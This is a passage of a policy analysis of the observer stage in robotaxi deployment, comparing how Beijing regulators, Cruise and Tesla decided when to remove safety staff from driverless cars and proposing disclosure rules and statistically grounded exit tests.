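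### What companies should disclose

A company could remove most of the ambiguity by grouping its driverless miles by where its staff were: an observer in the front, an attendant in the back, a chase vehicle following, or no staff in or near the car. It should count remotely driven miles separately. For miles with an observer or chase crew, it should also state whether they could stop the car.

This would take Tesla little work, because its safety report already divides the total by city and gives separate figures for night, rain and rush hour. California's DMV could require the same from every company by adding one column to the monthly mileage report.

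Companies would have a weaker case for keeping observers and chase cars secret as commercially sensitive staffing than for withholding their operating areas, because anyone on the pavement can see an observer or a chase car. Tesla opposed mandatory disclosure of its operating areas on trade-secret grounds before the Public Utilities Commission in 2026, and the Commission still required a few high-level details. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, argues in a statement published by Waymo that detailed public data on crashes and mileage supports independent research and public trust. A single mileage total mixes miles driven with an observer and miles driven with an empty cabin, which researchers comparing crash rates need to distinguish.

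Separate mileage totals for driving with and without a chase car would have been most useful in the first weeks of a service, when the totals are small and press coverage is heaviest. In January 2026, a two-row table would have shown investors how far Tesla's cars had driven with another Tesla following them and how far without one.

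## How long the stage lasted and what ended it

If an observer is a temporary precaution, the company or the regulator should be able to say what will end it. An exit test is a condition set in advance that the cars must meet before the observer leaves, such as a mileage, a rate of interventions or a trial on a closed course. Beijing's regulators wrote down part of such a test. Cruise and Tesla are not known to have published one, although both presumably had internal targets.

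### Beijing's written rules

Beijing's figures come from the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's November 2020 trial rules for road testing, *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试管理实施细则（试行）*. Under these rules, a test counts as "unmanned" whether the test driver is in the driver's seat, in another seat, or at a remote post outside the car.

To start such tests, a company had to earn a grade of T3 or higher in the city's closed-course assessment and pass a separate closed-course trial of unmanned driving. Its cars also had to have driven more than 30,000 kilometres on the road in automated mode without losing control or having a crash for which the company was mainly responsible. It could then test up to five cars, and could apply for more after 40,000 kilometres of unmanned testing with the same clean record.

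Baidu was the first company to meet these conditions, according to Traffic Technology Today's *Baidu granted first permits for fully driverless road tests in Beijing*. Monika's *Baidu permitted to have unmanned driving test in Beijing* reported that a safety operator still had to sit in the driver's seat at the initial stage.

The rules required the employee to have more control over the car than Tesla's or Cruise's arrangement provided. A test driver, inside or outside the car, needed at least 50 hours of practice and had to be able to switch the car instantly to manual mode and control it with remote-control equipment. Under SAE International's definition, a person in the passenger seat with that equipment would be a remote driver. But the April 2022 permits came under newer rules, so these requirements may not have applied to those cars.

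Each car also had to send live data to a supervisory platform, including every control command from outside the driver's seat and its source. Beijing's officials could therefore count how often an observer intervened. The test driver who signed the day's plan was legally the car's driver, wherever he or she sat, and so had a strong personal reason to intervene early.

### Beijing's permit steps

The city planned to move the employee out of the car in stages. CarNewsChina's *Beijing opened 1,000 km of driverless test roads* (2022) listed the stages as an employee in the passenger seat, then in the back seat, then working remotely. Road tests moved through these stages ahead of public rides.

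| Date | Permission | Where the employee was | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Road tests | Front passenger seat | 20 square kilometres, outside rush hours |
| April 2022 | Public rides | Front passenger seat | 10 Baidu and 4 Pony.ai cars, 60 square kilometres |
| November 2022 | Road tests | Back seat | 10 cars each, 60 square kilometres |
| By about January 2023 | Road tests | Remote post | 10 cars each |
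| April 2023 | Public rides | Remote post | 10 cars each, 60 square kilometres |
| September 2023 | Paid public rides | Nobody in the car | Yizhuang district |

The seat in the first row is inferred from CarNewsChina's list. CnEVPost's *Baidu, Pony.ai get green light to conduct driverless tests without safety officers* (2021) reported that the October tests had no safety officers in the vehicles.

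Public rides without a safety driver began on 28 April 2022 in Yizhuang, a suburb in south-east Beijing. Transport Topics' *China Grants First Driverless Taxi Permits to Baidu, Pony.ai* reported that the permits required a supervisor in the front passenger seat. Baidu's cars took passengers only in the daytime, and Pony.ai's rides were free. By then Pony.ai had done 200,000 kilometres of unmanned testing across China, according to China Electronics News (2022). That is a better basis for allowing these rides than the 80,000 kilometres officials cited for Beijing, although it includes testing in other cities.

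On 21 November 2022 the city let both companies test with nobody in the front row, according to CnEVPost's *Baidu, Pony.ai given green light to test self-driving cars* (2022). Beijing E-Town (2023), the development zone that includes the test area, announced on 20 April 2023 that the public could now hail cars with no staff aboard, and that each company had first tested ten empty cars for three months. Those tests must have begun by about 20 January, so attendants rode in the back seat for at most two months before the first empty cars ran. Public passengers may never have shared a car with a back-seat attendant.

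Fares began five months later. According to a headline of 10 July 2023, listed in APAS's *Auto News August 2023* (2023), Beijing was opening a commercial pilot with no staff in the car. In September, China Daily's *Beijing Enters into Robotaxi Commercialization* (2023) reported that both companies had confirmed they could charge fares.

It is much less clear what the cars had to achieve between one step and the next. Huanqiu's *百度获中国首批自动驾驶主驾无人许可* (2022) reported that the rules behind the April 2022 permits were stricter than those for road tests on safety management, data security and handling risk, but it gave no figures. CarNewsChina mentioned "MPI", the design of backup systems and minimum-risk manoeuvres as measures of a company's technology. It expanded MPI as "Message Passing Interface", a programming standard, but the term almost certainly meant miles per intervention. If so, the city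 was using the right kind of measure, but it is not known to have published a pass mark.

Baidu and Pony.ai also took all six steps together. Two companies with separately written software are unlikely to have reached the same reliability at the same time on six occasions. The regulator's calendar probably set the dates, and each company only had to be good enough when the next step opened. Baidu's permits in other cities also suggest this. In August 2022, while its Beijing cars still needed an observer in front, Baidu received permits to run paid rides with no staff aboard in Chongqing and Wuhan, as Fan noted. Beijing's streets may have been harder, which would be a good reason to wait, but the observer's presence there was not a direct measure of what Baidu's software could do.

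The city repeated a similar sequence on faster roads. Automated taxis began running on several highways and ring roads in September 2024. Pony.ai did not announce unmanned tests on highways and expressways until January 2025, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Launches Unmanned Autonomous Driving Tests on Expressways and Highways* (2025). The announcement came 16 months after paid rides without staff started in Yizhuang.

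### Cruise's two observer stages

In San Francisco, Cruise's observer stage lasted about 11 months, from December 2020 to the first trip with no employee in the car in November 2021. It is not clear whether the observer moved to the back seat during that time, as Cruise had planned. Press reports of Cruise's plans gave no mileage or intervention rate that would trigger the next step.

The first stage therefore ended on Cruise's own judgment. Less than two years later, the dragging crash happened and Cruise's permits were suspended. This doesn't prove that Cruise removed the observers too early, because a system can pass a sensible test and still fail badly later. But Cruise had published no test, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the cars had met a reasonable standard that missed this kind of failure or had never had to meet one.

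Cruise's second stage began in Houston in October 2024 and ended without the company moving on to empty cars. General Motors announced that December that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work.

### Tesla's removal of its monitors during 2026

Musk forecast unsupervised rides by the end of 2025 instead of setting a condition that Tesla had to meet first. The rides began three weeks late, on 22 January 2026, seven months after the Austin launch. When he made the forecast, he could not have known how often monitors would have to step in during December 2025. The delay is mild evidence in Tesla's favour, since it suggests that the company did not treat the date as binding.

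For the next six months, Tesla's Austin fleet included cars with and without monitors. Potter, in *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards*, reported that 14 Teslas were operating without human supervision in June, down from a peak of 25. The number should have risen steadily if Tesla was simply clearing cars one after another.

Poor counting may explain some of that fall. The figures come largely from Robotaxi Tracker, which collects rides logged by app users. Its creator, Ethan McKanna, told The Verge in August that some of its metrics had been lagging. A week before, the site had shown 28 active unsupervised cars in six markets, and he had since found nearly twice that number in Austin alone, according to The Next Web. But undercounting could have created the fall only if the tracker's coverage had worsened between the spring and June. UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in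 San Antonio* reported that Tesla's own data also showed fewer paid miles in the second quarter than in the first, though that total may include the Bay Area cars with human drivers.

Tesla is not known to have explained the reduction. It may have found a fault and put monitors back, moved cars to other cities, or taken some off the road for repairs. Putting monitors back would have been responsible, and a company with a published test could have announced it without embarrassment.

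Monitors seem to have left Austin's Model Ys in early August 2026. The tracker logged 170 rides without a monitor, in 54 different cars. If those rides were a fair sample, fewer than about 2% of all Austin rides could have had a monitor. The sample was not random, however, because people who log their own rides are probably enthusiasts, and McKanna had spent the summer as an intern with Tesla's robotaxi team. Riders' posts supported his account, and Bonk (2026) cautiously reported the change in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Tesla did not announce the end of the stage, so the best evidence for when it ended comes from a website to which passengers contribute.

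Tesla then used monitors again for a new vehicle, the Cybercab. In an August 2026 crash report filed with NHTSA, a Cybercab with a monitor aboard drove into a water-filled pothole in a parking lot at 5 mph, according to AutoGuide. The car has two seats and no steering wheel, so a monitor takes up one of the seats and cannot take over the driving. Tesla was giving its own employees rides that month, and public rides began in early September. The monitored stage for the Cybercab may have lasted only weeks, although Tesla had also been testing versions with steering wheels and human drivers.

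Tesla was sensible to start with a monitor again on a different model because, although much of the software may be the same, a different body changes the cameras' positions, the braking and the blind spots. As a result, Tesla had removed its monitors from one model but not from another in the same city in the same month.

By late 2026 Tesla was expanding quickly. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) reported that the state register listed 42 Teslas in late May and 1,302 on 10 November, though not all of them were carrying riders. Teslarati also reported that Model Ys in Dallas had run around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat since 11 November. Public Cybercab rides reached Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Tesla announced its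 San Antonio service without saying whether safety staff would be in the cars, UA.News reported. Tesla also planned to deliver Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, to private owners from December.

### The lengths compared

| Operator and place | Observer stage began | First trips without staff aboard | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu and Pony.ai, Beijing road tests | October 2021 | By about January 2023 | Up to 15 months |
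| Baidu and Pony.ai, Beijing public rides | April 2022 | April 2023 | 12 months |
| Cruise, San Francisco | December 2020 | November 2021 | 11 months |
| Cruise, Houston | October 2024 | None | About 7 weeks |
| Tesla, Austin, first Model Ys | June 2025 | January 2026 | 7 months |
| Tesla, Austin, all tracked Model Y rides | June 2025 | August 2026 | 13 months |
| Tesla, Austin, Cybercab | By August 2026 | September 2026 | Perhaps a few weeks |

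Tesla's stage was the shortest of the three main cases if it ended with the first rides without monitors, and the longest for public rides if it ended when monitors disappeared from the tracked trips. The later date is more useful for judging when Tesla trusted its whole Austin fleet, but the earlier date is more useful for judging the risk, because pedestrians near the few cars without monitors had by then lost whatever protection the monitor gave them.

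The length of an observer stage is, by itself, weak evidence of safety. Fourteen cars working six hours a day collect much less data in a year than a hundred cars working all night. Twelve months on quiet streets could also be worse preparation than seven months on busy ones. None of the operators has published the miles, streets and interventions for its whole observer stage, which a fair comparison would need.

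### Steps set by a regulator and steps set by a company

If a regulator holds two rivals to the same rule, neither can remove its observers early to impress investors. Beijing's 2020 rules also required officials to withdraw approval after a crash that killed or badly hurt somebody if the test car was mainly at fault, or after serious violations such as driving against the traffic. A company that made a major change to its automated system had to stop testing the affected cars and apply again.

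But a regulator can have its own reasons to hurry. Huanqiu presented the April 2022 permits as part of Beijing's effort to speed up the development of connected cars. Jia reported that national agencies had set a goal of mass-producing vehicles with significant self-driving features by 2025. Officials who are supposed to promote an industry may allow the next step because the schedule calls for it. Two companies moved together six times, which is consistent with officials following a schedule, but also with a cautious regulator making the faster company wait for the slower one.

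Steps set by the company are easier to adjust. Tesla could remove monitors from a few cars, put them back overnight, and begin again with a new model without waiting for a permit. A regulator that approves each change might take months to respond to what engineers had just learned. The company's flexibility helps the public only if it is as ready to slow down as to speed up, and the apparent fall in the spring of 2026 is the only sign that Tesla ever slowed down.

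The two systems are most alike in how little outsiders can see. Beijing collected the observers' commands but is not known to have published them, and Tesla kept its intervention figures private. Residents of Yizhuang had more reason than residents of Austin to believe that an independent party had checked the cars, but they could not repeat the check themselves.

### What a published exit test would contain

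The published 2020 rules set conditions for removing one employee from the car. Companies testing with volunteer passengers needed both a test driver and a test engineer on board. The engineer could be left out if the passengers agreed in writing and the cars had met the conditions for the next stage, which included driving 100,000 kilometres in the previous stage without a crash or traffic offence for which the company was mainly responsible.

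A similar test for the observer would first specify the vehicle model, software version, streets, hours and speeds that a pass covers. Miles driven between 10:00 and 16:00 should not count towards a pass for night service.

A test for ending the stage would then limit the failures that the observer had to correct. To show with 95% confidence that its cars met Brad Templeton's standard of 500,000 miles without help, a fleet would have to drive about 1.5 million miles without an intervention that engineers judged necessary. With one such intervention, it would need about 2.4 million miles. Twelve cars driving 100 miles a day each would take nearly three and a half years to drive the shorter distance, and 100 cars would take five months. By the usual estimate, Tesla's Austin cars had driven about 800,000 miles with monitors when the first monitors left, so they could not have passed this test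 even with a perfect record.

Some abilities are better tested directly than by waiting for them to come up on the road. *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle*, a draft city standard for passenger cars from the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation, includes tests of emergency avoidance, minimal risk manoeuvres, human takeover, unmanned operation and the link between the car and remote staff. It also sets overall conditions for passing. For a car about to lose its observer, the most useful trials would cover situations in which only the observer would otherwise act: a blocked sensor, a collision the car has to detect by itself, or a lost data link.

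The test would also need a rule for when the observer comes back, such as after any crash in which the car failed to detect that it had hit someone, or when the rate of serious errors rises above the limit set for removing the observer. It would have to specify who checks the evidence, since the result depends on which interventions count as necessary.

### The case against fixed thresholds

Engineers can object that any published number becomes a target. If the test counts interventions, a company can tell its observers to wait longer before pressing the button, which would improve the figures but make the streets more dangerous. A company can also drive its miles on wide, empty roads or argue about which crashes count. Beijing's 2020 rules counted a crash against a company only if the company bore main or full responsibility, so they could leave out some crashes that a robotaxi provoked,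 as Tesla's first-contact rule can.

Rules about software changes cause a different problem. If every major update resets the mileage count, the company has a reason to delay a safety fix until after the company passes. If updates don't reset the count, the company may pass based on the record of software the car no longer runs.

The most serious objection is that distance thresholds low enough to be practical are weak evidence of safety. A system that caused one crash every 40,000 kilometres (25,000 miles), about eight times the estimated rate for human drivers with unreported crashes included, would have a 47% chance of driving Beijing's first 30,000 kilometres without a crash, and a 17% chance of also driving the next 40,000 without one. Fatal crashes are too rare for such thresholds to measure. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it was at least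 as good as American drivers, which would take a thousand cars driving 100 miles a day more than eight years.

Low thresholds are still useful for catching very bad systems. A system that crashed every 10,000 kilometres on average would have only about a 5% chance of passing Beijing's first requirement, and a 0.1% chance of passing both. The five-car limit between the two also restricted how much harm such a system could do if it passed the first. A low mileage is reasonable evidence for allowing five cars but weak evidence for allowing a thousand, so the required evidence should grow with the fleet.

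Most of the gaming is also easier without a published test, because a company can choose whichever figure looks best when it removes the observer. If the threshold is published, outsiders can at least see when somebody has moved it. A threshold is reasonable as a minimum. Cars that fail it keep their observers, and engineers and a regulator still have to ask what the number left out before accepting a car that passes. Beijing's 2020 rules came close to this, since a panel of experts had to assess each application even after the company had met the mileage and closed-course requirements.
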